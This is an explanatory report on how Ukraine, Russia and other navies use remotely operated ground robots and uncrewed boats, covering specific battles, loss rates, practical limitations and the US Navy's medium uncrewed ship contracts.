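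Washington Technology's spokesperson said the operator was some 10 kilometres away, while NC13's officers told Jacoby that the operators sat two and a half miles (four kilometres) behind the line and used radio. According to Bidochko, many early ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, so radio alone could have been enough at four kilometres, but 10 would probably have required a relay or a satellite. The accounts also disagree on the date. Washington Technology places the defence in the summer of 2025, while the other two accounts that give a date place it at the end of that year. The operators may have moved during the six weeks, or somebody may have misremembered.

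All these accounts rely on the people who ran the operation or built the robot. Defence Leaders took its story from DevDroid, which had interviewed Makar. The Atlantic Council quotes Mykola Zinkevych of the Third Army Corps, who seems to be Makar, since other reports name Zinkevych as NC13's commander. None of the accounts includes the number or size of the Russian attacks, or the number of rounds fired. We therefore can't tell how hard the Russians tried to take the crossroads, though a heavy machine gun with drones overhead could plausibly have kept small groups away for six weeks.

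### Assaults without soldiers

Attacking with robots is harder, because the vehicles have to cross ground the enemy is watching. Khartiia, a Ukrainian National Guard unit, tried it near Lyptsi in December 2024. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* describes the attack as Ukraine's first documented all-robot assault, while CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth* calls it "one of the first" anywhere to use only ground robots and drones. Bidochko reports that the US Army's training command studied the attack and in June 2025 recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineers robots that can breach obstacles. Both recommendations concern getting the vehicles to the enemy, which suggests that this was the main difficulty.

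Several smaller attacks followed. In February 2026 Khartiia's Lava regiment cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk using ground robots and drones but no infantry, according to the Milwaukee Independent. In May the 100th Mechanised Brigade used three robots against a shelter. One drew the defenders' attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives, according to 24 Канал's Russian-language news report *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). In July an uncrewed boat put an armed robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit.

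Robots have also attacked alongside soldiers. Makar described one such assault to Ukrainska Pravda. A robot carrying explosives blew up the enemy position before the infantry set off, and a second drove across the field beside them until its operators sent it at a target. Another robot, armed with a grenade launcher, gave covering fire over the open ground. Artillery killed one Ukrainian soldier, and a supply robot brought the body back. This seems more practical than an all-robot assault, since the robots do the most exposed work and the soldiers can still search the position when they reach it.

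The largest robot attack reported so far took place near Lyman and became public on 6 November 2026. Russian Telegram channels counted 28 Ukrainian vehicles, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Two had Mk 19 grenade launchers, 18 carried two single-shot AT4 anti-tank weapons each, for a total of 36 shots, and eight carried explosives. The robots attacked Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division near the Chornyi Zherebets river, and the Russians say they stopped them with air-dropped bombs and large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, according to 24 Канал. No Ukrainian infantry took part.

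The attacks near Lyptsi and Kupiansk contradict 24 Канал's claim that this was the first assault to use only robots, though it may well be the first on this scale. All the numbers come from the Russian side, which had reason to exaggerate both the attack and its own success. But there is video of the battle, and the Ukrainian reports accept that the vehicles did not get through.

Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won but thinks it won't matter much, because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. This could be right if the defenders had only just enough drones ready, but it is less convincing if the vehicles were too slow and too visible. At 15 kilometres an hour, a robot needs at least eight minutes to cover the last two kilometres, which gives drone pilots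 ample time to attack it. The attackers may also have had a goal other than taking the trench. Ukrainska Pravda describes operations that send robots forward without soldiers to draw enemy fire, and such an attack could reveal where the Russian drone crews were even if it failed.

### How often the vehicles get through

According to NC13's own data, 75 per cent of the vehicles it sends into the kill zone, the strip on either side of the front where drones attack anything that moves, reach their targets and complete their missions. The Lowy Institute reports that another Ukrainian officer said robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions.

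Both could be accurate. NC13 is an elite unit that spends hours planning a route from satellite pictures, helps design its own vehicles and can presumably wait for a better night. The officer was talking about bad conditions, with many Russian drones and rough ground. The vehicles may also have had different jobs. A vehicle carrying explosives only has to reach its target, but a reusable supply cart also has to get back. A cart with a three-in-four chance of completing each leg returns only 56 per cent of the time.

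Sending several vehicles should make it much more likely that at least one arrives, provided they fail independently. If each of three vehicles has a 75 per cent chance, at least one will arrive 98 per cent of the time, and even at 20 per cent the figure is 49 per cent. But vehicles that travel together can fail together, as can sentry guns that share a cable. On the night Jacoby watched, NC13's three carriers drove in a line, 30 to 40 yards apart. A few kilometres from the target, the operator of the leading carrier backed it up towards the others. A single Russian drone then destroyed two of the carriers, and the explosion destroyed the third.

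The other figures on losses are rough. Bidochko reports that Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. At Kryzhanivska's prices, that comes to between $600,000 and $4.5 million a month. Ukraine's counts of Russian losses also seem to conflict. The headline of Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, gives a larger number for less than one year than the General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022. "Hit" may include damaged vehicles, or two drone crews may each have claimed the same one.

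Losing a vehicle matters less if it spares a person. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. At the same prices, six robots would cost $60,000 to $180,000, and the alternative was to send rescue teams over the same ground.

Some designs fail even without enemy interference. Only five of 13 manufacturers passed a live-fire test conducted by the 3rd Assault Brigade and the Snake Island Institute, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Defence Leaders describes what appears to be the same trial, in which operators sat in a bunker with a restricted view, drove the vehicles along a route of six to seven kilometres and then had to shoot accurately after crossing uneven ground. Makar said that the aim was to put manufacturers in the soldiers'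 conditions, not to declare winners. Even so, this is a poor result for products on sale during a war, and real routes are often two or three times as long. A commander in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion said that many platforms do well in trials but fail the first time a unit uses them, according to Euromaidan Press' *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil*.

### Batteries, jams, mud and drones

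An electric vehicle's battery has to power driving, sensors, the radio and the turret. The corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that there is never enough charge or ammunition, and that units use bigger batteries or fit two to four on each vehicle. More batteries leave less of the payload for ammunition. A robot that runs out while covering a crossroads can go back for more, but one that runs out during an assault is exposed to enemy fire and cannot shoot back.

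A machine gun jam that a soldier could clear in seconds may end a robot's mission. Ukrainska Pravda reports that some manufacturers have begun to fit remote reloading systems, which should clear some stoppages. Driving and firing also shake bolts loose and damage electronics, so crews inspect every connection after each mission. Someone therefore has to be close enough to the front to receive the vehicle, even if the operator is farther away.

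Terrain causes many problems for ground vehicles. Ukraine's heavy black soil bogs them down when it is wet. Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics told The Strategist that tracks suit some areas and wheels others, and that makers often have to modify a design after reports from the front. Jacoby's list of hazards also includes snow, craters, abandoned vehicles and the fibre-optic cable that aerial drones trail behind them, which now lies tangled across the kill zone.

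All this makes journeys slow. Bidochko describes a robot called Bizon that evacuated a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026 along a route too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip of about 24 kilometres took 12 hours, an average of two kilometres an hour. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact with its operators, but the soldier survived. The Termit cart's 18 trips took 88.5 hours in total, an average of nearly five hours each.

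Drones have plenty of time to find a slow vehicle. A Khartiia commander told Ukrainska Pravda that FPV drones are the main threat to combat robots, especially drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot stop. DW followed a supply robot nicknamed "Dream" whose pilot sat 40 kilometres away. The pilot stopped it halfway because an enemy drone was in the area. About an hour later a drone attacked it, and the crew watched on their screen as its cargo caught fire. Stopping may make a robot harder to notice, but the robot cannot take cover in a ditch as a soldier would.

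Units have tried to shorten the drive. In September 2026 the Third Army Corps used heavy bomber drones to drop explosive ground robots behind Russian lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* (2026). This let the robots avoid the mined and watched strip in between. Militarnyi's *UGVs With Grenade Launchers Attack Russian Positions During Operation Vivaldi* (2026) reports that NC13 also fitted explosive carriers with grenade launchers, so a carrier can do some damage from a distance even if it never reaches the trench.

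### Heavier vehicles

Thicker armour would protect a robot from bullets and fragments, but it adds weight, heat and cost. Bidochko explains that Ukraine has mostly accepted higher losses in exchange for light vehicles that it can replace quickly. The Vatag, one of Ukraine's heaviest models, carries a 25 mm Bushmaster, the type of cannon on the American Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. Its developer says that the chassis could carry 40 artillery rockets instead. The Vatag appeared with its cannon at an exhibition in 2025, which does not prove that it works in battle.

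Ukrainian crews usually keep large platforms on the second or third line, where fewer FPV drones reach them, according to Ukrainska Pravda. They dig in the vehicles, which can then watch their sectors for days. A robot used this way is close to a sentry gun, like the American SWORDS robots in Iraq, but it can drive away if the line moves.

Ukraine has also converted old vehicles into uncrewed light armour. In September 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade sent two Soviet armoured personnel carriers filled with explosives into the Russian rear near Lyman, according to NV's *Ukrainian troops turn old APCs into unmanned bombs to breach Russian defenses* (2026). An old carrier can hold far more explosive than a dog-sized robot, and its hull will stop rifle fire. It only has to survive one journey, so its designers don't have to plan for reloading, repair or return.

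The United States has tried to develop new armoured robots for its army, with little success. The army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme stalled over cost or survivability, as the earlier Future Combat Systems programme had, Bidochko writes. By September 2026 the army had instead activated an organisation called Mission Autonomy to connect existing machines into packages for particular jobs, starting with combat engineering, fires (artillery and other long-range weapons) and logistics. The army used to specify every detail first, but officers now begin with a battlefield problem and work out the requirements with companies.

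At the Detroit launch, someone with years of experience in army robotics asked whether this was just another reset. The new approach does address a real fault in purchasing. Bidochko argues that a system designed to buy 40 vehicles over ten years can't buy 4,000 that will be obsolete by spring. But the earlier programmes stopped because armoured robots were too expensive and too easy to destroy, and the new approach doesn't solve either problem.

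Bidochko counts at least 32 documented models of Russian ground robot, of which at least 20 have seen combat. They include the Kurier, the Depesha and the Impuls, which carry supplies, evacuate casualties or fight. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, told the Milwaukee Independent that Russia probably has fewer robots at the front than Ukraine and that poor communications have held it back. Poor communications also hampered the Uran-9, a much heavier Russian vehicle with a cannon, when Russia tried it in Syria. The Lowy Institute says Russia is also working on robots that launch FPV drones and on a combat platform called Cultivator.

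Shmyryov of Brave1 says that the Russian state picks one or two designs and funds those. This seems inconsistent with a list of 32 models, but Bendett mentions that Russian frontline units also improvise their own vehicles. The state may be buying a few designs in quantity while soldiers build the rest.

### Can they replace infantry?

According to the Lowy Institute, Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps, has argued that units making full use of UGVs could need up to 30 per cent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer. His corps then took part in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near Lyman in September and October. Zinkevych said robots did up to 80 per cent of the supply work there and 90 per cent of the evacuation of the wounded. According to 24 Канал, they in effect replaced about 6,000 infantry.

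The basis for the 6,000 figure is unclear, and such numbers can be misleading. The Lowy Institute compares the 200 tonnes that one brigade's robots moved in a month to 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. But if each soldier carried one such load a day for 30 days, about 333 could move the same weight. That is still a lot of people for a brigade short of infantry, and each would have had to cross the kill zone every day.

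In 2024 Ukraine's General Staff estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses by up to 30 per cent in the units they support, Bidochko reports. This modelled figure concerns casualties, whereas Biletskyi's 30 per cent concerns the number of soldiers a unit needs.

Robots that can carry supplies to a position cannot necessarily take and hold it. "No machine can read the battlefield the way a soldier can," NC13's deputy commander told Jacoby. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the Milwaukee Independent that armies will always need infantry to occupy and control terrain. In RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, the land-warfare specialist Robert Tollast likens ground robots to tanks without infantry support. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls the capture a milestone but predicts that robots will make the most difference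 in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

The 45-day defence is the best evidence against them. A robot did the work of a machine-gun team and, if its operators' account is right, kept the Russians from advancing. But it fought from a prepared position, with drones overhead and a crew to reload it. In an attack, soldiers still have to search cellars, check bodies, guard prisoners and hold the ground against counterattacks at night.

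Some units have also moved away from armed robots after trying them. Pavel Shurmei, who commands the Kastuś Kalinoŭski Regiment, said his soldiers experimented with machine-gun vehicles but now use UGVs mainly for supply. Trybushna thinks combat vehicles are still uncommon because armies have not worked out how to use them in large numbers. She estimates that replacing most frontline positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 vehicles a year, three to four times Ukraine's target for 2026. Each vehicle would need charging, loading and repair, and most would need their own operator, who may need up to six weeks of training. Biletskyi's figure of 30 per cent seems plausible if it includes the people who used to carry ammunition and stretchers. Reaching 80 per cent would require robots that can search a captured trench and stay in it.

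## Uncrewed boats and ships in coastal waters

Attacking a ship is easier for a robot than attacking a trench, because the robot crosses open water instead of mud and craters, and nobody has to search or hold the place where the ship sank. Ukraine has almost no large warships, but since 2022 its small uncrewed boats have sunk or damaged Russian ships in the Black Sea, and in November 2026 they sank one in a Libyan port. The United States is buying much larger uncrewed ships, at around $40 million each, to carry sensors and weapons across oceans.

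### Sizes and roles

The smallest armed type is the explosive boat, which is about as long as a large car and makes a one-way trip. A patrol boat carries a gun on a remote weapon station and returns after its mission. A mine-hunting boat tows a sonar above the seabed, or releases a small underwater vehicle to inspect and blow up what the sonar finds. Its operators stay on a ship or pier outside the minefield. Some boats carry missiles or FPV drones, so they can attack from a distance and may survive to attack again. Medium ships have a flat deck for shipping containers, which can hold sensors, missiles or ordinary cargo.

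| Role | Example | Length | Range or endurance | Top speed | Payload | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive boat | Magura V5, Ukraine | 5.5 m | 800 km | 42 knots | 320 kg of explosives | About $250,000 |
| Armed patrol boat | Maritime security USV, Singapore | 17 m | More than a day | Over 25 knots | 12.7 mm machine gun | Undisclosed |
| Mine-hunting boat | Seagull, Israel | 12 m | About four days | 32 knots | Sonar and mine-disposal vehicles | Undisclosed |
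| Missile boat | ULAQ, Turkey | 11 m | 400 km | 35 knots | Light guided missiles | Undisclosed |
| Medium ship | Marauder, United States | 55 m | Up to 10,000 km | Over 25 knots | At least 25 tonnes | About $40 million |

Most of these figures come from manufacturers and navies, and a manufacturer's top speed usually assumes calm water. Ocean News' *Saronic’s Marauder Advances to US Navy MUSV At-Sea Testing* gives the length, speed and range of the Marauder, made by the Texas company Saronic. The payload is the US Navy's minimum requirement, and the price is an average over three designs. At that price, one ship costs as much as 160 Maguras.

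### How Ukraine attacks a ship

Two Ukrainian agencies run most of the attacks. Military intelligence uses the Magura, and the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) uses the Sea Baby, which is slightly longer and carries a charge of about 850 kilograms. In late 2025 the SBU presented a version that it said could travel 1,500 kilometres carrying up to two tonnes.

A Magura cruising at 22 knots takes about 20 hours to travel 800 kilometres, so transit takes up most of a long mission. Its operators sit on land and steer by camera through a satellite link. Near the target they speed up, and at 42 knots the boat covers the last five kilometres in less than four minutes. It lies so low in the water that a ship's radar and lookouts may not detect it much before this final run, particularly at night.

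The boats attack in groups because the defenders will probably destroy some of them. Ukraine's intelligence chief said that six Maguras sank the missile corvette Ivanovets at the start of February 2024, according to Euromaidan Press. Ukraine sent nearly two tonnes of explosives against a fairly small ship, which displaced 469 tonnes and had a crew of 41 (ItaMilRadar, 2024). The operators of the later boats could see on their screens what the earlier ones had done, and in the published video one boat heads for a hole already in the hull. A person steers each boat all the way and can turn it aside until the last few seconds, provided the link holds.

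Two weeks later Ukraine's military said its boats had sunk a landing ship, as Novikov reported in *Ukraine military says it used sea drones to sink Russian landing ship* (2024). In March the boats attacked the Sergey Kotov, a two-year-old ship with a crew of 80, near the strait between Crimea and Russia. Bukvy's *Russian corvette destroyed in the Black Sea* reports Ukrainian intelligence's claim that five boats hit the ship, and puts its cost at $65 million. Five Maguras cost about $1.25 million, or a fiftieth as much. The real difference was probably smaller, because this comparison leaves out the boats Russia destroyed in failed attacks, which Ukraine has little reason to publicise.

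The running totals are also hard to compare. Euromaidan Press counted the Ivanovets as at least the 17th Russian ship that Ukraine had destroyed or damaged, while Bukvy counted the Sergey Kotov, about five weeks later, as the 26th destroyed. Ukraine did not destroy nine ships in those weeks, so the two counts must follow different rules. Both also include ships hit by missiles. For uncrewed boats alone, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine* (2025) reports the SBU's claim that Sea Babies had struck 11 Russian ships by October 2025, a figure that may include ships that did not sink.

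The SBU also says that these strikes forced the Black Sea Fleet to begin moving its headquarters from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to the Russian port of Novorossiysk in late 2023. The boats surely contributed, but so did the cruise missiles that hit the headquarters building that September. After the loss of the Ivanovets, British intelligence judged that the fleet could still carry out its three main tasks of long-range strikes, patrols and support. By August 2026 officials in Kyiv were claiming only that air and sea drones had limited the fleet's movements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An overnight Ukrainian blitz damages Russia’s Black Sea naval stronghold, Zelensky says* (2026). That seems about right, because a ship that stays in harbour can still launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities but cannot easily blockade Ukrainian ports.

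### Russian defences and boats with missiles

Besides moving ships east, Russia stretched floating barriers across harbour entrances and mounted more machine guns on its ships. It also sent helicopters and fighter aircraft to search for the boats in open water. The aircraft were effective because a Magura could not outrun them or shoot at them.

Ukraine therefore began to put anti-aircraft missiles on the boats. On 31 December 2024 its military intelligence service said a Magura had shot down a Mi-8 helicopter off Crimea with an R-73, a missile normally carried by fighter aircraft. In May 2025 the service said a larger model, the Magura V7, had shot down two Su-30 fighters near Novorossiysk with American Sidewinder missiles. Both missiles home in on heat, so a small boat can fire them without carrying a large radar. These claims come from the service that operates the boats, although it released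 video to support them.

A missile-armed uncrewed boat can be useful even if it rarely hits anything. Helicopter crews will probably keep their distance from it, which makes it harder for them to hit a five-metre boat with a machine gun. Other Ukrainian boats have carried FPV drones towards the coast and launched them at air-defence vehicles on land. In July 2026, a boat extended this carrier role by putting an armed ground robot ashore on the Kinburn Spit.

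Russia has also built explosive boats. In August 2025 its Defence Ministry said that one had sunk the Simferopol, a Ukrainian reconnaissance ship, at the mouth of the Danube.

None of these measures has made the eastern Black Sea safe for Russian ships. *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi* (Altman, 2026) reports that Ukrainian boats attacked the port of Sochi, well beyond Novorossiysk, for the first time in September 2026. Ukraine is also trying to attack underwater, where barriers and machine guns are less effective. In December 2025 it said that an underwater version of the Sea Baby had disabled a submarine in harbour at Novorossiysk. Russia denied that the strike caused any damage (gCaptain, 2025).

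### From tankers to a corvette in Benghazi

Merchant ships are easier targets than warships because they are slow and usually unarmed. On 28 November 2025 Sea Babies hit two empty tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, off Turkey's Black Sea coast. Both belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet", the ships that carry its oil despite sanctions. An SBU source said that the attack disabled both tankers and that they could have carried nearly $70 million of oil, according to Kyiv Independent's *'Successful' Ukrainian naval drone strike disables 2 Russian shadow fleet tankers*. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Sea Baby Naval Drones Hit Two Tankers in Black Sea* (2025) adds that the Sea Babies had been upgraded with a longer range and stronger warheads. In 2026 the SBU used another model, the Mamai, against the tanker Louise 1, by its own account in *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities* (2026).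 Uncrewed boats also struck the Arctic Metagaz, which was carrying more than 60,000 tons of liquefied natural gas, in the Mediterranean that March, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026).

The Merkury, an 1,800-ton corvette that joined the Russian navy in 2023, is the newest warship that Ukraine's uncrewed boats have sunk. It had stopped at Benghazi, in eastern Libya, to refuel and take on supplies. At dawn on 22 November 2026, uncrewed boats entered the port and hit it. Satellite pictures later showed the ship capsized with only its bow above water. President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed the next day that Ukraine was responsible, as ABC News reported in *Ukrainian naval drones sank Russia's Merkury warship in Libya, Zelenskyy confirms* (2026).

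Zelensky said that Ukraine had used seven boats. The Associated Press, citing an initial investigation, reported that the defenders destroyed at least four and that two hit the corvette (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea*). These counts are consistent if the seventh boat struck a cargo ship near the port the same day. UNITED24 Media's *Beyond the Black Sea* supports this, saying that the seven boats attacked both ships. The cargo ship's identity is also uncertain. Zelensky called it the Angara, while Ukrainian media identified it as the Ascalon.

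If two of the six boats that attacked the corvette got through, each had about one chance in three. Assuming boats succeed or fail independently, both boats in a pair would fail 44 per cent of the time, and all six in a larger group would fail only 9 per cent of the time. This estimate rests on a single battle, and the crew of a ship in a friendly port may have been less alert than one at sea. Still, the figures may help explain why Ukraine sends its boats in groups, and they suggest that gunfire stops many of them.

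Two boats may have been enough partly because the corvette was carrying missiles. UNITED24 Media reports that video analysed by the trade publication Maritime Executive appears to show the explosion setting them off in their launch cells.

Benghazi is about 1,000 miles from Ukraine, so which other ports the boats might reach depends on how they got there. The Associated Press's sources said the boats came from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya, while the SBU says a "mothership" carried them to the launch area. Both accounts may be partly true, since a ship could have collected the boats from such a base, but the SBU also has an obvious reason to protect its hosts. A mothership would worry Russia more, because it would put almost any harbour within range.

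UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, describes the attack as part of a naval drone campaign that hit five Russian military-linked vessels in 12 days, from the Gulf of Finland to Libya. It isn't clear that boats carried out all five attacks. Altman and Rogoway write that little is known about the strike on a Russian warship in the Gulf of Finland on 11 November, and they call the attack on a cargo ship in the Baltic ten days later only a suspected drone attack.

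Attacks so far from the war affect people who have no part in it. Al Jazeera's sources said Libyans as well as Russians died at Benghazi, and the eastern Libyan authorities called the strike a violation of their sovereignty. The cargo ship in the Baltic, the Sparta II, caught fire and drifted into Finnish waters, where Finnish, Estonian and Russian emergency services fought the fire. An operator using a boat's camera can recognise a corvette fairly easily, but probably can't see who is working on the quay behind it.

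### Patrols and mine-hunting

Other navies have mostly used uncrewed boats for routine work such as patrols. Israel's Protector, made by Rafael, is a nine-metre inflatable-hulled boat with a machine gun on a remote weapon station. Israel has used it for harbour and coastal patrols since the 2000s, and Singapore took some to the Persian Gulf in 2005. In 2017 Rafael test-fired Spike guided missiles from one.

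Singapore's current boats are larger, at 17 metres, and its navy began regular patrols with them in early 2025 in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The boats steer themselves around other traffic, while operators ashore respond to suspicious vessels with a loudspeaker, lights and, if necessary, a 12.7 mm gun. This is much like the work of a sentry gun at a checkpoint, except that a boat can move closer to inspect a vessel.

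Mine-hunting is probably the least controversial use for an uncrewed boat, and it may be the most useful in peacetime. The work is slow and dangerous, and the target is an object on the seabed. Mistaking a rock for a mine wastes an explosive charge, but a mine mistaken for a rock can sink the next ship to pass, so people still check the sonar images. Belgium and the Netherlands have ordered 12 ships that stay outside the minefield and send in 12-metre boats with sonar. Britain and France have bought a similar system from Thales, Singapore has its own mine-hunting boats, and Israel's Elbit sells the Seagull for hunting mines and submarines.

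It is harder to say what Turkey and China have in service. The Turkish missile boat ULAQ hit a target in a live-fire test in 2021, but that does not show that the navy has the crews, spare parts and plans to use it. Turkish companies have since shown several more designs, some with torpedoes. China's state shipbuilder has displayed the JARI, a 15-metre boat with a gun, missiles and torpedoes, and at the Zhuhai air show in 2024 it exhibited a three-hulled vessel 58 metres long, which is bigger than the Marauder. Both craft have been built, but their exhibition is weak evidence that the Chinese navy uses them in any numbers.

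### The US Navy's medium ships

The American programme began with research into submarines. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research ran the project that produced Sea Hunter and its sister ship, Seahawk. Each is about 41 metres long and displaces 142 tonnes, according to the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025). They scout with sensors, helping crewed ships see farther and find submarines. They joined several exercises and spent five months in the western Pacific with two larger prototypes, Ranger and Mariner, before returning in January 2024.

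The Navy also planned a heavier ship, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, to carry extra missiles for the fleet. It would have been more than 200 feet (61 metres) long and displaced about 1,500 tons, according to NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships. Crewed destroyers have a fixed number of launch cells and cannot easily reload them at sea, so a cheap ship full of missiles would let them fight longer.

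In 2025 the US Navy merged its large and medium uncrewed ships into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The Navy's director of surface warfare said that its future fleet "need not include large and/or exquisite, uncrewed platforms", according to Defense Daily's *Navy Surface Warfare Director Confirms Merging Medium And Large USV*. The new craft had to carry containers about as heavy as the Mark 70, a missile launcher built into a shipping container. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still advising Congress on whether to fund several dozen of them. By the end of March the Navy had cancelled the programme and invited bids for a new "family" of medium ships. Rebecca Gassler, who is in charge of buying the Navy's robotic systems, said the cancelled programme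 served one specific mission and the new one covers many, according to Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out* (2026).

*US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (Barrett, 2026) lists the new requirements: a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a 25-ton load, autonomous operation by day and night, and the ability to survive sea state 7 (waves of six to nine metres). At that speed, a ship would run for 100 hours, just over four days, on its fuel.

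The bidders included traditional shipbuilders and companies that mainly write software. Navy Leaders' *Seven Firms Make US Navy MUSV In-Water Tests Shortlist* explains that Galliano Marine Services is part of the offshore-shipping group Edison Chouest and worked with the weapons company Anduril, while PacMar used software from HavocAI. The Navy chose seven firms in May 2026 and tested their entries at sea over the summer. According to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026), the tests examined whether a vessel could detect its surroundings, follow the international collision rules and complete a long mission. Those were sensible priorities after accidents in American tests the year before.

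HII, the largest American military shipbuilder, ran its test in the Gulf of Mexico over 13 days while the Navy monitored it, according to Naval Today's *US Navy orders 10 ROMULUS USVs from HII* (2026). Thirteen days is a fair trial of navigation software but a weaker test of engines and pumps that may have to run for months. The Navy had also told firms to prepare a stand-in vessel for the tests, so a good result would not necessarily show that the finished ship works. None of the abilities the Navy named involves firing a weapon, though it may have tested others.

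On 29 September 2026 the Navy announced contracts for 30 ships, ten each from Galliano, HII and Saronic. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the average price is $40 million and that the first ships are due before the end of September 2027. Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines each receive $15 million for completing the tests. Ceder says that the seventh firm, Birdon, also completed them, but does not list it among the firms due that payment.

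Thirty ships at $40 million each would cost $1.2 billion. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Selects 7 Contenders for the MUSV Program* says the 2026 budget provided $1.95 billion for 36 ships, or about $54 million each. The extra $14 million per ship may pay for testing or for the equipment that goes in the containers. If it pays for the equipment, the $40 million price covers a ship with little combat equipment. The same article says the Navy plans to buy 81 ships by 2031, although its yearly figures add up to 83.

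Two excluded companies sued in July. Blue Water Autonomy had already spent money on a ship for the cancelled programme, and complained that the Navy misread its proposal and applied overly restrictive criteria. Saildrone said it learned of its exclusion from a news article. It pointed out that its vessels had travelled more than 2.5 million nautical miles since 2012, and that letting it into the sea trials would cost the government almost nothing. The companies redacted much of their filings and the Navy would not comment, so it is hard to judge who is right. Most of Saildrone's experience comes from small, wind-driven craft that carry sensors slowly for months, and pushing 25 tons through the sea at 25 knots is a different engineering problem. Neither suit stopped the September contracts.

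These ships have the range to cross oceans but are small enough to work close to shore. Seahawk displaces less than a third as much as the small Ivanovets. The Navy wants to increase its number of such vessels in the western Pacific from four to 30 by 2030. A war there would probably take place around islands and straits, and a medium ship could bring a container of missiles or a submarine-hunting sonar to those coasts from thousands of kilometres away. For inshore patrols the Navy has used much smaller craft. A photograph in DefenseScoop (2026) shows three of them exercising in the Persian Gulf in 2023 beside the USS Indianapolis, a crewed ship built for coastal waters. The Navy seems likely to keep using smaller craft inshore, because a $40 million ship is too expensive to leave among fishing boats with nobody on board.

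### What changes when nobody is on board

Sailors spend much of their time on maintenance, such as cleaning filters, tightening fittings and noticing when a pump sounds wrong. On an uncrewed ship, a blocked fuel filter can end the mission. When Sea Hunter sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back in 2018 and 2019, people from an escort vessel went aboard for short periods to check its electrical and propulsion systems. Designers mainly address this problem by duplicating equipment, fitting two engines and two generators where one of each would do, but this takes up space and money that removing the crew was meant to save.

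The Navy requires its new ships to monitor their own condition and report it to the operator. They must also be able to stop all radio transmissions on command and keep sailing, so that an enemy cannot find them by their signals. While silent, a ship cannot alert the operator to an overheating engine, a fire or an intruder climbing aboard. It also cannot send images from its cameras, so anyone who arms such a ship has to decide beforehand what it may do with its weapons during radio silence.

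Fire is also harder to fight on an uncrewed ship. A crew with hoses can follow a fire through the compartments, whereas an automatic system can do nothing more once it has released its gas or foam. But a crew can fail too, and the Merkury's crew of about 90 could not save their ship. An uncrewed ship can have sealed, airless spaces that would suffocate a crew, which helps a good deal against fire. If the ship is still lost, the loss is only financial.

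An uncrewed ship also cannot send a boarding party. Coastal patrols often end with somebody boarding another vessel to check its papers, search the hold, and arrest or rescue people. Singapore's uncrewed boats can approach a suspicious vessel, question its crew and follow it, but sailors still have to come out in another boat to board it. Uncrewed patrols therefore reduce the number of people needed to keep watch, which takes up most of the hours, but the navy still needs a crew within reach to board vessels.

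Uncrewed vessels are vulnerable to capture because nobody is aboard to stop strangers from boarding. In August 2022 an Iranian vessel towed one of Saildrone's craft in the Persian Gulf and released it only after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A few days later an Iranian warship lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Iran returned them the next day, and the US Navy said their cameras were missing. Whether such craft count as warships, which would give them stronger legal protection, is still disputed. In September 2022 a Ukrainian explosive boat washed up near Sevastopol, and the Russians had a chance to study it several weeks before the first large attack on the city's harbour.

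An explosive boat can destroy itself to avoid capture. Blowing up a $40 million ship in peacetime is harder to justify, especially if the people on deck are fishermen who have come to see what it is. Guns could keep boarders away, but an operator would have to decide from a camera picture whether to shoot at people who may only be curious. Erasing the ship's computers is milder and protects the software, but it leaves the ship to whoever has it. The simplest protection is to keep a crewed ship nearby, as the Americans did in the Gulf, though this uses some of the sailors that the uncrewed ship was meant to spare.

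Designers can also leave room for a crew. Ranger and Mariner are converted commercial vessels with a bridge and cabins, so sailors can take them in and out of harbour, make repairs and stand watch in crowded water. DARPA's 180-foot ship Defiant, by contrast, has no accommodation. Leaving out bunks, galleys, corridors and fresh water let the builders simplify the hull and use more of it for fuel and cargo. Defiant should be cheaper for the work it can do, but a repair crew could not live aboard if its steering failed in a busy strait.

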